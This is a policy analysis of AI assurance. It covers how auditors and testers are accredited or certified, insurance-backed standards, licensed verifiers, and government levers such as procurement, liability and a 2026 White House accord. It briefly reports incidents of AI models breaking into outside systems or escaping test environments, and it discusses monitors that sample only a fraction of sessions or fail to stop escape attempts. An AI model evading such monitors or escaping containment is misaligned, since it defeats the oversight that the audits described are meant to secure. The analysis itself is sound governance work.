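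The experiment changed several things at once, so we can't tell how much the payment mattered by itself. The repeat measurements may be the hardest part to copy for AI, because two testers may not agree on what counts as a failure, whereas a second inspector can put a probe in the same chimney. Random assignment also needs enough competent testers, so it could work for hospital chatbots before frontier models, which few organisations know how to examine.

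The Federation of American Scientists proposal for federally funded research centres is appealing because state-funded testers do not need to please a client. Governments can also put pressure on testers, but long-term budgets and a right to publish would give testers some protection.

METR takes no payment from Anthropic for its assessments and relies on donations. This is better than a fee, but METR still depends on AI companies and donors. Several AI companies give it access and free use of models, and it has acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access. Donors also have their own views. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that critics have attacked some evaluators for their links to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement with a strong interest in AI risk.

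A small group of hospitals could pool money for testing without waiting for a law. If 20 hospitals use the same chatbot and a rigorous test costs £60,000, each would pay £3,000. They could choose the tester together without the supplier's input, set the failure limit before the test and share the full results. The supplier could still correct factual mistakes.

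## Judging assurance providers when there is no standard to judge them by

The 20 hospitals that share the cost of a test still have to choose a tester, and they may not be able to tell a good one from a bad one. If they were choosing a medical laboratory, they could check its accreditation. To accredit a laboratory, assessors from a national body compare its staff, equipment and records with a formal standard, and watch its scientists at work. No formal standard describes how to test a medical chatbot, so assessors would have nothing to compare the tester's methods with. The hospitals need some other reason to trust the firm, such as its staff's qualifications, its record of finding faults, or the money it would lose by being wrong.

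In ICAEW's *Trusted AI assurance roadmap outlines three quality assurance models* (2025), Esther Mallowah of the chartered accountants' institute said that assurers can apply ISAE 3000, an international assurance standard, to AI, though she thought it debatable whether this was sufficient. The standard covers how to plan an engagement, collect evidence and word the conclusion, whatever the subject, but an accountant who uses it also needs suitable criteria to judge the subject by. ACCA, another accountancy body, made a similar point about AI in *AI security*, saying that assurance requires checks against a well-defined and preferably public standard. An accountant who followed ISAE 3000 would keep good records and stay independent of the chatbot's supplier, but would still have to decide which missing facts in a summary count as errors.

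### The three routes in the British roadmap

In its September 2025 roadmap, the UK government compared three ways to raise the quality of assurance firms but gave no prices for any of them.

| | Credentials for individuals | Certification of processes | Accreditation of firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject of the check | A person's skills and conduct | One method, such as a bias audit | An organisation's competence and impartiality |
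| Who decides | A professional body or a certifier | A certifier working from a technical standard | UKAS |
| Main costs | Training, exams and fees | A long approval for each method | An assessment of the whole organisation |
| What the hospital still wouldn't know | Whether the person had enough time and access | Whether the method suits its chatbot | How good the firm is at work the accreditation doesn't cover |

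Credentials for individuals come in two forms. In professional certification, people study a subject and show what they have learned. In professional registration, an industry authority checks a person's existing skills and experience against a professional standard, as in law and dentistry.

Several organisations already certify AI auditors, including BABL AI and ForHumanity. For *Going pro?* (2025), Groves, Winecoff and Bogen interviewed 15 people with experience of assurance, evaluation, standards or training. One complained that some certificates only look nice while others imply real ability, and "it's hard to know which". Buyers who can't tell which certificates imply ability still can't use them to tell good auditors from bad ones, so the lemons problem remains.

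A voluntary certificate can also put off the best people. Another interviewee said that many experienced practitioners don't need one, and the researchers warned that a certificate could even become a sign of inexperience. Suppose there are 200 auditors, half of them good, and an exam passes 90% of the good ones and 40% of the weak ones:

| Who sits the exam | Good auditors among the certified | Good auditors among the uncertified |
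|---|---|---|
| All 200 | 90 of 130 (69%) | 10 of 70 (14%) |
| All the weak auditors but only half of the good ones | 45 of 85 (53%) | 55 of 115 (48%) |

The exam is equally hard in both cases, but if half of the good auditors don't take it, a hospital learns almost nothing from the certificate.

### Certifying the method

In process certification, a certifier checks a particular method that an assurance firm uses. For example, a firm could have the way it tests a model's performance certified. Buyers would better understand what they were paying for, and British firms might find it easier to sell abroad because the certificates would be based on international standards.

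The UK government's main evidence on cost and delay is a 2021 survey by the research company Qualtrics about the Common Criteria, a scheme in which a company states what its security product protects against, an approved laboratory tests those statements, and a national authority issues the certificate. Approval takes six months to a year on average.

The comparison probably exaggerates the cost. Common Criteria certificates mostly cover products, and a company may need new approval when it changes a certified product. An assurance firm could use one certified method for hundreds of clients and spread the cost among them.

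The delay is a stronger objection, because methods for testing AI change quickly. Suppose a firm improves its method every four months and approval takes nine months. By the time the certificate arrives, the firm has replaced the certified version twice. It can go back to selling that version or sell a better one without a certificate.

Assurance firms also combine methods to suit each client. A firm might use a certified bias test alongside its own uncertified method for finding missing allergies, and a hospital could easily assume the certificate covered both.

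The case for checking methods rests partly on the World Privacy Forum's 38% figure for faulty metrics in AI governance tools. The roadmap overstates this figure by treating every tool as a possible user of such metrics. The Forum's review, *Risky Analysis*, covered just 18 tools, many of them guidance and frameworks from governments and international organisations. One problem it identified was the use of the "four-fifths rule" outside its original setting, American employment law, where it is a rough guide that treats it as a warning sign when one group's selection rate is below 80% of another's. The review is good evidence that official-looking documents can spread a poor metric, but it can't show how many British assurance firms do poor work.

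### Accrediting the firm, and the UKAS pilot

A hospital would learn most about the firm as a whole if UKAS accredited it, because UKAS checks an organisation's impartiality as well as its skills. But the government thought general requirements would be hard to write because assurance firms offer such different services. For the near term, it suggested that UKAS instead accredit a certifier, which would check the assurance firm's management system. The hospital would then know that the firm trains its staff and handles complaints properly, but not how many missing allergies it overlooks.

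UKAS piloted accreditation for one kind of assurance, the certification of AI management systems against ISO/IEC 42001. It assessed the certifiers against ISO/IEC 17021-1, which contains general rules for bodies that certify management systems. ISO/IEC 42006 adds requirements specific to AI. UKAS assessors also watched certifiers at work in the UK, the United States, China and India. By September 2025, seven certifiers were close to finishing the process and 12 more were partway through.

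BSI was the first of the seven to gain accreditation, on 17 November 2025, according to BSI (2025). Two more have followed. Manufacturing Chemist's *ISOQAR among first UK bodies to gain UKAS accreditation* (2026) reported ISOQAR's accreditation in March, and LRQA has announced its own. The pilot is now over, and UKAS's *Artificial Intelligence Management Systems (AIMS)* invites further applications through its ordinary process.

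The pilot shows that accreditation can work for AI once a standard exists, but it was slow. ISO published ISO/IEC 42001 in December 2023, so nearly two years passed before UKAS accredited anyone to certify against it. If a standard for testing medical chatbots took three years to write and accreditation took as long as it did here, hospitals would wait about five years for the first accredited tester. (It could go faster, since the Dutch accreditation body had already accredited BSI.)

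BSI's announcement, reproduced by the Association for Advancing Automation as *BSI first to gain UKAS and RvA accreditation to certify ISO/IEC 42001*, includes a warning about a "wild west" of unchecked or unaccredited providers. BSI had an obvious interest in the warning because it had just become the only UKAS-accredited provider of this certification. But a January 2026 report on defence and security from Imperial College London also called for certification schemes for AI assurance providers, and for sector-specific requirements.

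### Why the government began with individuals

The government concluded that professional credentials had the most potential in the near term and that the market wasn't mature enough for process certification or accreditation. This makes sense in one respect, because a professional body can describe a good auditor before anyone agrees on the best test. A skilled auditor can also change methods when a new kind of AI appears, without waiting for a standard to be revised.

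Officials had a model in the UK Cyber Security Council, which oversees professional standards in cyber security. Its Standard of Professional Competence and Commitment sets out what practitioners should be able to do, and the Council divides the field into specialisms. Employers can use the standard to work out which kind of specialist they need. But cyber security already had established qualifications and testing methods when the Council began work in 2021, whereas AI assurance has far fewer of both.

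The government worked with the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI, to find out what AI auditors need to know. Their research found that every auditor needs to understand risks, law, ethics and the sector concerned, and to consider an AI system's wider effects on society. Governance auditors also need leadership and strategy skills, while those who test systems need deeper technical knowledge. Firms mostly trained their own auditors because outside courses were expensive and of little practical use. Courses in cyber security, data science and internal audit covered some of the skills, but newcomers had no clear way into the work.

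These findings support better training but weaken the case for relying on individual credentials. Few people know enough about medicine, law and machine learning to audit the hospital's chatbot alone, so the hospital needs a competent team. ICAEW's *New standard for firms certifying AI management systems* likewise notes that one person doesn't naturally have all the skills needed to audit an AI management system. Groves and colleagues recommend separate certification tracks for different specialisms, which would help a firm show that its team has all the expertise an audit needs. They also warn that people with a general certificate might wrongly think themselves qualified to judge a system in a specialised sector.

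Certifying people doesn't avoid the lack of agreement about methods. The interviewees in *Going pro?* broadly agreed that assurance professionals need technical, legal and risk management knowledge, but disagreed about how much of each they need and how to apply it. Many also thought their own organisation was best placed to certify people. Like a certificate for a method, a certificate for a person could go out of date or suggest a false consensus.

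Individual auditors also don't control the conditions they work in. An employer may give a well-qualified auditor three days for a job that needs ten, or accept a contract that doesn't include access to the logs. If faulty metrics are as common as the roadmap suggests, a scheme that examined methods would find them more directly than one that examined auditors.

Singapore's AI Verify Foundation started with firms instead. It isn't the country's national accreditation body, so its approval has a different status from UKAS's. But unlike UKAS, it had already seen the five firms it accredited test real products in its pilot.

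A public body could go further and measure how well firms find faults. Suppose NPL planted 20 known faults in a copy of a chatbot and passed every firm that found at least 14. A firm with an 80% chance of finding each fault would pass about 91% of the time, and one with a 50% chance would pass about 6% of the time, assuming that finding one fault doesn't affect the chance of finding another. The firms wouldn't have to use the same method, so the trial could begin before a standard existed. Its organisers would need new faults for each round, and firms that did well on planted faults might do worse on real ones.

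Even so, work on individual skills can help with the other routes. ISO/IEC 42006, for example, sets skill requirements for certifiers' staff, and a good skills framework could help UKAS judge whether a firm has the right people.

The routes have already begun to overlap. On 18 August 2026, UKAS extended the accreditation of PECB, a company that certifies people, to cover its credentials for ISO/IEC 42001 lead auditors and lead implementers. A year earlier, the roadmap had found no AI assurance credential from a UKAS-accredited organisation. PECB (2026) describes credential holders as "implementing and auditing AI systems", which is too broad. The standard concerns management systems, so a hospital shouldn't take the credential as proof that its holder can test a chatbot.

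### The AI Assurance Consortium

In June 2026 DSIT launched the AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium to prepare for a new AI assurance profession. BCS, the chartered institute for IT, leads it for an initial one-year term. BCS's *Government launches new consortium to build trust in AI* lists the other core members: UKAS, BSI, NPL, the Ada Lovelace Institute, the Chartered Quality Institute and two independent experts. Companies contribute through an advisory group that techUK leads.

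BCS's *AI assurance leading a new profession responsibly* sets out five areas of work, each with something to deliver in the first year:

| Area | First-year output | Possible use to the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Skills | A framework of skills and competencies | Checking that a tester's team has the right people |
| Ethics | A voluntary code and a registration process | Checking who has agreed to follow the code |
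| Information access | Requirements for different kinds of assurance | Asking the supplier for the right records |
| Data standards and work with other countries | Recommendations | Comparing British and foreign credentials |
| Building the profession | Recommendations on growth and on certification or registration | Little direct use at first |

The consortium doesn't appear to have published its code, framework or map of information needs yet. techUK's *One year on* (2026), the programme for a September event, describes all three as under way. Buckley's *AI Assurance in Critical National Infrastructure* (30 November 2026) credits the consortium with "driving work on the profession" but names no finished document. The consortium's first year runs until about June 2027, so it hasn't missed a deadline, but a hospital choosing a tester now gets no help from it.

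The information map may be the most useful output in the short term, because a hospital could copy it into a contract without waiting for a profession to develop. The code of ethics could also help without a technical standard, by requiring auditors to disclose who pays them, report changes in the scope of their work and refuse jobs they don't understand. But the penalty for breaking a voluntary code is weak, because auditors who lose their registration can keep selling audits. Two people interviewed for *Going pro?* wanted regulators to enforce the rules.

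BCS has an interest in the outcome because, as a membership body that offers certifications, it could gain members and customers from a new profession. It called for AI assurance professionals to be registered before the government chose this route, and has said that its recommendations "feature throughout the Roadmap". Its advice may still be right, and its experience of setting professional standards is a good reason to involve it. But the consortium still has to choose between certification and registration, and it would help if members with nothing to sell led that part of the work.

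Surveys show that registration is popular. Engineering Council reports that 82% of the more than 2,000 UK adults in a YouGov poll for BCS thought that IT professionals in high-impact AI roles should have to register and meet independent standards. O'Sullivan (2026), in *AI industry needs to 'professionalise', says deputy president of Britain's chartered institute*, reported in September that four in five BCS members wanted recognised ethical training or certification. Neither survey measures whether registered people carry out better audits. The public may also expect too much from official marks. Groves and colleagues cite a British survey in which 53% of respondents wrongly believed that AI tools need certification before they reach the market.

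The consortium has also lost the department that created it. In July 2026, a month after the launch, the government announced that it would divide DSIT's work among other departments. *Machinery of Government changes* (Cabinet Office, 2026) moves AI strategy and the AI Security Institute to the Cabinet Office but doesn't explicitly assign assurance policy to anyone. *Government admits Burnham's Whitehall shake-up leaves tech policy in limbo* (Koopman, 2026) reports that ministers admitted in September that parts of the former department still had not been assigned to another department. The consortium can write its documents without a minister, but it will need one to give the code the promised government backing.

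### AIUC-1 and the accountants' SOC 2 report

Private companies can write their own standards much faster. AIUC-1 is a standard for AI agents from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), an American start-up that combines certification with insurance. It covers privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and harm to society. An auditor checks the controls of the company seeking certification, and testers try to make its agent fail. The certificate lasts a year, with new tests at least every three months, which suits products that change often.

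Companies can pair AIUC-1 with SOC 2, an examination that many software suppliers already buy. An independent accountant reports on the supplier's controls over security and, if the supplier chooses, over availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on a particular date, while a Type 2 report also covers how well they worked over a period of months. Accountants can add criteria from another framework to the same examination, so a supplier could use much of the same evidence for both.

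The pairing partly solves the problem of who vouches for the assessor. American accountants need a licence to issue SOC 2 reports, and other accountants regularly review their firms' work. But those reviewers are audit experts who may know little about AI. A firm could collect good evidence that the hospital's supplier restricts access to patient records and still choose a poor test for missing allergies.

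Supporters of insurance-backed certification argue that insurers have a reason to insist on good tests because they pay when something goes wrong. The strength of that incentive depends partly on how much the policy covers. Suppose a more thorough audit costs an extra £30,000 and cuts the chance of a £1 million claim from 10% to 5%. It saves the insurer an average of £50,000 in claims, so it is worth buying. If the policy caps payouts at £400,000 per claim, the saving falls to £20,000 and the insurer does better with the cheaper audit. The patients and the hospital bear any loss above the cap.

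Insurers also care only about harm that leads to a claim. If a chatbot recommends slightly less care for women, few of those women may find out. And AIUC writes the standard, approves the auditors and earns money as the scheme grows. A formal standards committee is slower, but outsiders such as hospitals can vote against a draft, which they can't do with AIUC-1.

### Licensed verification organisations

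The state could also license the organisations that check AI systems. Jack Clark and Gillian Hadfield proposed in 2019 that governments license private regulators and require AI companies to buy their services. The American think tank Fathom now promotes a voluntary version, which its vice president Shana Mansbach described at a panel in February 2026. According to Digital Watch's *Who Watches the Watchers Building Trust in AI Governance* (2026), it would work like this:

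1. Regulators define the outcomes they want, such as child safety, privacy or human control over a system.
2. The government authorises independent verification organisations to test for those outcomes.
3. A company that wants verification has one of them test its system.
4. A system that passes earns the company a "rebuttable presumption" that it met a heightened standard of care.

If a verified chatbot left out an allergy and the patient sued, the court would presume that the developer had been careful enough. To win, the patient would have to overturn that presumption with evidence. A weak verifier could therefore miss the fault and also make it harder for patients to get compensation.

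Mansbach argued that ordinary regulation is too slow for AI and that governments lack the technical staff for it. Licensed verifiers could change their tests without waiting for a new law, and competition between them would reward better testing. But verifiers could also compete by being lenient, as bond rating agencies seem to have done, because developers want to pass. Licensing prevents this only if the regulator can recognise lenient verifiers and is willing to withdraw their licences.

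Counting accidents wouldn't be enough to identify a lenient verifier. Suppose a good verifier approves 50 chatbots and each has a 2% chance of causing serious harm in a year, while a lenient verifier's 50 chatbots each have a 4% chance. A regulator would expect one harmful chatbot a year from the good verifier and two from the lenient one. But the good verifier would have two or more about 26% of the time by chance. The regulator might need several years of records to tell the two apart, and by then both would probably have changed their methods.

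Other members of the panel doubted that the tests are ready. Stephen Clare, a lead writer of the International AI Safety Report, said that existing benchmarks are narrow and soon out of date. At the beginning of 2025, he said, British government testers could find a universal jailbreak in minutes, but with the latest models they needed seven to ten hours. A verifier that still tested for only an hour would pass a model that a patient attacker could break.

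Hiroki Hibuka, a Japanese specialist in AI law, asked who decides how safe is safe enough. A self-driving car will have fewer accidents on a straight motorway than in a crowded city, so whoever chooses the test route also influences the result. He thought acceptable levels of risk need democratic debate. Under Fathom's proposal, regulators could set those levels as part of the outcomes, but if they asked only for "child safety", the verifiers would choose the levels themselves.

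The regulator would probably have to repeat a sample of each verifier's tests. That would take technical staff, and Mansbach's reason for using private verifiers is that the regulator lacks them. But it would need fewer staff than if it tested every product itself, and it could borrow them from a body such as NPL or AISI.

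## How governments create demand for independent assurance

Even a hospital that can tell good testers from bad ones may find that its supplier won't pay for either. Suppose a rigorous outside test of the chatbot costs £60,000 and would bring the supplier £20,000 in extra profit. The supplier will skip the test, even if it would prevent far more than £60,000 worth of harm to patients. A government can change the supplier's mind in four ways, listed here roughly from the gentlest to the most forceful:

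| Instrument | What the supplier loses by skipping the test |
|---|---|
| Public purchasing | Sales to public bodies |
| Insurance and liability | Insurance cover, a lower premium or a defence in court |
| Negotiated commitment | Reputation and the goodwill of officials |
| Legal duty | Money, through fines |

### Public purchasing

If public hospitals refuse to buy an untested chatbot, and selling to them would earn the supplier £100,000 in profit, the test becomes worth £120,000 to the supplier. The supplier can still skip the test and sell to private clinics, so this requirement works best where the government is a large customer.

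US agencies have bought cloud computing in this way for more than a decade. Under a programme called FedRAMP, a supplier has generally needed an accredited outside firm to assess its security before agencies could use its service.

A purchasing rule creates demand for independent assurance only if the buyer won't simply accept the supplier's word. In July 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that prioritise accuracy, objectivity and ideological neutrality, according to Akin Gump's *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying Executive Orders* (2025). An agency could hire a firm to measure accuracy, but there is no agreed test for ideological neutrality, so two honest testers could disagree about the same model.

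OpenAI's *A Blueprint for a Federal Framework* proposes third-party audits and a "procurement gate", a condition developers must meet to sell to the government. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a reviewer objects that the proposal looks like a list of obligations, when they must happen in order and depend on steps it doesn't state. The objection is fair, because officials can't turn away developers that fail an audit until they have decided what the audit examines and who may carry it out.

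Governments can also make an outside check a condition of access to something a company or university needs, such as advanced chips. The US Commerce Department approved the consulting firm Alvarez & Marsal as the third-party security consultant for part of Shaheen III, a supercomputer at a Saudi university. The firm's *Verifying The Stack* (2026) describes this role, recommends making such oversight a regular part of AI deployments, and discloses the firm's stake in the idea.

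Nobody seems to have measured how many AI checks any of these purchasing rules has caused.

### Insurance and liability

Suppose the chatbot's supplier has a 2% chance each year of facing a £10 million claim from injured patients, and a good test would halve that chance. The test would save an average of £100,000 a year in claims, so the supplier has a financial reason to buy it if it costs less than that. If the supplier is insured, the insurer has the same reason to insist on the test or offer a discount for it.

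Insurers can support testing before a formal standard exists. In 1894 American fire insurers started paying for tests of electrical equipment at what became Underwriters Laboratories, which published its first standard, for fire doors, in 1903. AIUC's insurance-backed certificates rely on a similar incentive, but there is little public evidence yet on how many companies have bought an AI audit because an insurer asked for one.

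Legislators can strengthen the incentive by giving companies a legal defence if they pass a check, as in the proposal for licensed verification organisations. They can also weaken it by protecting companies that haven't passed one. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), a bill introduced in February 2026, would have protected frontier developers from liability for critical harms that they didn't cause intentionally or recklessly. A developer could qualify by publishing a safety protocol and a transparency report, by agreeing to follow EU safety requirements, or by making a suitable agreement with a federal agency.

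If a law like that covered the chatbot, the supplier could protect itself from most claims by publishing the two documents. The £60,000 test would no longer save it £100,000 a year, although it would prevent just as many injuries. A liability shield creates demand for independent checks only if developers have to pass one to qualify for the shield.

### The 2023 White House commitments

A company that refuses to make a public safety promise while its rivals make one may look careless to customers and officials. Governments can use this pressure to negotiate commitments without passing a law.

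On 21 July 2023, the Biden administration announced voluntary commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. According to Akin Gump's *White House Partners with Industry on AI Commitments* (2023), the companies promised to test their systems' security internally and externally, partly through independent experts, and to share information about risks. PBS's *White House sets AI safeguard agreements* noted that the commitments called for third-party oversight without specifying who would audit the technology or hold the companies to account.

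OpenAI's blueprint for a federal framework counts the White House commitments among the "building blocks" that already exist, because frontier developers have adopted them. However, when Wang, Huang and colleagues scored the public behaviour of 16 companies, including some that had joined later, in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), the average was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%. The average for protecting model parameters from theft was only 17%.

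These scores depend on what companies disclosed, so a company that protected its models well but said nothing about it would score badly. This is especially a problem for security, where companies have good reasons to keep quiet. The reliance on disclosure is also a weakness of the commitments themselves, because outsiders can't hold a company to a promise if they can't see whether the company kept it.

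The Biden administration presented companies' voluntary AI commitments as "an important first step" towards laws, as Tech Policy Press' *How Tech Companies Can Make Recent AI Commitments Count* (2023) noted. Three years later, the White House again chose a voluntary agreement.

### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

On 29 September 2026, Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Trump ordered federal agencies the same day to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". Microsoft and Amazon, which had made the 2023 commitments, didn't sign the accord.

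The meeting followed several incidents in which AI models had broken into outside systems or reached beyond their test environments. In the accord, the companies agreed to set up four layers of controls and audits, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes:

1. Internal controls. The company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, both in training and in use. The monitoring covers cyber security, biosecurity and chemical threats. The company should also make sure that its models don't hack or enter technical systems in unintended ways.
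2. An internal checking team. Its members confirm that the controls, monitoring and detection work as intended, and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An external auditor or evaluator. This outsider independently assesses whether the same controls are working.
4. An independent committee of the board. The directors on it receive reports from the people running the controls and from the internal and external auditors. They also make sure that the company deals with what the auditors find.

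For example, a company might use software that cuts off any model trying to leave its test environment. The internal team and the external auditor would separately try to get past the software. If both succeeded and nobody had repaired the fault by the next meeting, the board committee should ask why.

This structure is sensible because each layer can catch mistakes in the one before. But the accord leaves much undefined, including the standard that the controls have to meet. The auditor assesses whether they are "operating as intended", and the company decides what it intends. If a company designs a monitor to examine one in every 100 of a model's sessions, and the monitor does so, an auditor who follows the accord's wording literally would have nothing to report, even though 99% of sessions go unexamined.

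The accord also doesn't set qualifications for the auditor or explain what makes one independent. The auditor reports to the board committee, and none of the four layers requires the company to publish anything. The accord creates no regulatory requirements, although it says that turning the measures into laws or regulations may eventually make sense. The companies agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices.

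### Hiring the auditor before setting the standard

The accord originally had no dates. Officials and the companies agreed on some at a meeting on 3 December 2026, and the White House published them in a statement that evening. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes much of the statement.

| Deadline | What each company should have done |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Formed an internal team and hired an external auditor to monitor model safety |
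| 31 December 2026 | Announced a process for putting the internal controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | Set minimum internal standards for the controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Held a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance |

(The statement lists SpaceX, another of Musk's companies, in place of xAI.) The companies agreed to hire an auditor and committed to having minimum standards, but they made a weaker promise about the board meeting, which they "will aim" to hold on time.

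The year-end promises also include plans for handling cybersecurity and biosecurity risks, according to *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026). Nobody has defined the "critical areas" that the controls should cover, and the companies face no penalty for missing a date. As Stan also reported, they have no deadline for finishing an audit.

The order of the dates is odd, because each company is supposed to hire an auditor up to a month before it decides what the auditor will check. Without criteria, an auditor could not honestly conclude in early January that a company's controls are adequate, or that they are better than another company's.

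The auditor could still describe the controls that exist on a given day, list the risks that none of them covers, and compare the company's conduct with any safety policy the company has published. Accountants have a suitable type of engagement, called agreed-upon procedures, in which they run specified tests and report the results without giving an overall opinion. For instance, an auditor might report that it tried 60 times to get a model out of its test environment and that the monitor stopped 57 of those attempts.

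A month's head start could even improve the standards, because an auditor can warn a company that nobody will be able to check a rule such as "monitor models appropriately" and suggest a rule with a number in it instead.

But a company that sees its results early may also be tempted to set a standard it already meets. If it learns in mid-January that its monitor stops 95% of attempts, it can set its minimum standard at 90% and be sure of passing. Singapore's advice to fix the pass mark before testing applies here too. An auditor who helps write the standard will also find it harder to criticise later. The six companies could avoid both problems by drafting common minimum standards and publishing them before any company sees its results.

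### The auditors' criticism and the case for self-policing

Avani Desai, the chief executive of the assessment firm Schellman, welcomed the accord but called for rules on who may carry out the assessments. She argues that two developers could meet the same commitment with assessments of very different rigour (Desai, 2026, *Schellman CEO*). One evaluator might accept a narrow scope, or test controls it had helped design, and customers might still read its favourable report as an endorsement of the whole system. She wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of conflicts of interest, published methods, and independent review of the assessors' work.

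*I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, 2026), a commentary by another auditor, also calls for rules. It adds that a credible market protects careful auditors from cheaper rivals who don't do the work properly, which is the lemons problem from the seller's side.

Both writers earn their living from audits. Stricter rules would bring their firms more work and could keep out competitors, including non-profits and university groups without the right certificates. Schellman already provides accredited AI assurance, so a rule that favoured accredited firms would benefit it. Such a rule might also exclude the people who are best at finding dangerous behaviour in frontier models, since existing AI accreditation mostly concerns management systems. Desai partly concedes this, writing that technical evaluators and assurance professionals have different skills and that neither background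 qualifies someone to assess everything.

However, the criticism doesn't depend on their motives. *Outsider Oversight*, an academic paper, gave a similar warning about AI audits in general, comparing them with audits of companies' social and environmental records, where conflicts of interest have damaged quality. It also warned that companies may ignore an audit's results, or use a well-executed audit for their own ends, as happened with AI hiring tools.

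The administration says companies should police themselves. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). His adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. The vice president also spoke in favour of working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

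A reasonable argument for this approach is that the companies know their own models best and can change a control in a day, while a legislature may take years to change a law. Six competitors accepted the same four layers within weeks of the worst incidents. If the government had first tried to define a qualified auditor, it might still be consulting on the definition. The accord also leaves room for later laws, so legislators could learn from the first audits before writing any.

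Self-policing works only if someone notices when a company breaks its word. Since the companies don't have to publish their auditors' reports, customers may never find out that a monitor failed. Officials could ask, and as the June directive to Anthropic showed, they can also pressure a company in other ways. But they may not want to embarrass firms whose success they are promoting. The companies' executives also have political influence. Greg Brockman, the OpenAI president who signed the accord, gave $25 million with his wife to a Trump-aligned political committee in 2025, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

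The public doesn't seem convinced either. The newspaper reported a September poll in which 73% of Americans worried that AI companies hadn't done enough to prevent serious harm. Trump said he was considering a 10-person board to police AI safety, which could help if its members were able to read the audit reports. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, signed the accord but told reporters it was only "a start".

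### State laws in California, New York and Illinois

A legal duty to test gives suppliers a financial reason to comply, which depends on both the size of the fine and the chance of being caught. Suppose the hospital's supplier would face a £200,000 fine if caught skipping the £60,000 test. With a 25% chance of being caught, the expected fine is £50,000. Adding the £20,000 in extra profit from testing brings the benefit to £70,000, so the test is worth buying. With a 10% chance, the expected fine is only £20,000 and the benefit falls to £40,000, so the supplier would be better off financially skipping the test.

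Three American states have passed laws on the safety of frontier models. All three laws put their heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | Illinois's SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with some duties from 2028 |
| Published safety framework | Yes | Yes | Yes, from 2028 |
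| Normal deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Annual independent audit | No | No | Yes, from 2028 |

California and New York still create some demand for outside evaluation. A large developer in California has to disclose how far third-party evaluators took part in its risk assessments, so a developer that used none has to say so. SB 1047, a bill that California's legislature passed in 2024, would have gone further and required annual audits, but the governor vetoed it.

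Illinois became the first state to require such audits when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 7 July 2026. The audit duty has "no analog in California or New York law", according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Legislators amended the bill after hearing concerns from Republican senators, the state's emergency management agency, the group Secure AI and Anthropic, which the law will cover. They clarified who may conduct the audit and what it includes, and moved the effective date from 2027 to 2028, as reported in Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*.

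None of these laws requires an audit of the hospital's chatbot. If its supplier builds on a large developer's model, the Illinois audit may provide some information about how that developer manages catastrophic risks, but none about whether the chatbot misses allergies.

### How Illinois can require an audit without an audit standard

The Illinois audits begin less than 18 months after Pritzker signed the law, probably too soon for a new formal standard to be ready. The law, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, compensates for this by borrowing what an audit standard would normally supply.

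The audit criteria come from both the law and the developer. An auditor checks compliance with Section 10 of the Act, which requires a large developer to write, publish and follow its own "frontier AI framework" for managing catastrophic risks. A catastrophic risk is the risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in specified ways such as help with a biological weapon or a model evading human control. The developer chooses what to promise in the framework, but it must cover ten subjects, including the thresholds at which a model becomes dangerous, the use of outside assessors and the protection of model parameters.

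Suppose a developer promises to test every new model on biological weapons tasks and to delay the release of any model that scores above 70%. The auditor can ask for the scores and release dates. If the developer released a model that scored 74%, the auditor can identify the breach without an outside standard. But if the developer had set the threshold at 90%, the same release would comply. The Act doesn't require the auditor to judge whether a threshold is sensible.

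The Act requires audits to be "consistent with generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". General auditing standards don't specify how many times to attack a model's safeguards. The reference to best practices could let auditors adopt better AI tests as they appear, without a change in the law. But the Act doesn't name anyone to decide which practices are best, so two auditors could use quite different ones.

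The Act is more specific about the auditor than the White House accord is:

| | White House accord | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | Not defined | Demonstrated competence, including experience of employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety |
| Independence | Not defined | Neither side may have a financial interest in the other |
| Payment | Not covered | The developer may pay, but not according to the result |
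| Access | Not defined | Everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of published documents |
| Publication | Not required | A summary and a redacted report within 30 days of receiving it |
| Penalty | None | Up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones |

The Act still leaves gaps. An accounting firm could qualify by contracting with a few safety experts, who might do most of the difficult work. The Act doesn't define "financial interest", so it isn't clear whether a firm that earns large consulting fees from a developer may also audit it, as Arthur Andersen did at Enron. The developer also chooses and pays its auditor.

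A developer that gives an auditor access to documents may require the auditor to read them on its premises and may restrict note-taking and copying. These limits are reasonable for material that a rival or a spy would want, but an auditor who can't keep notes will find it harder to defend a finding that the developer disputes.

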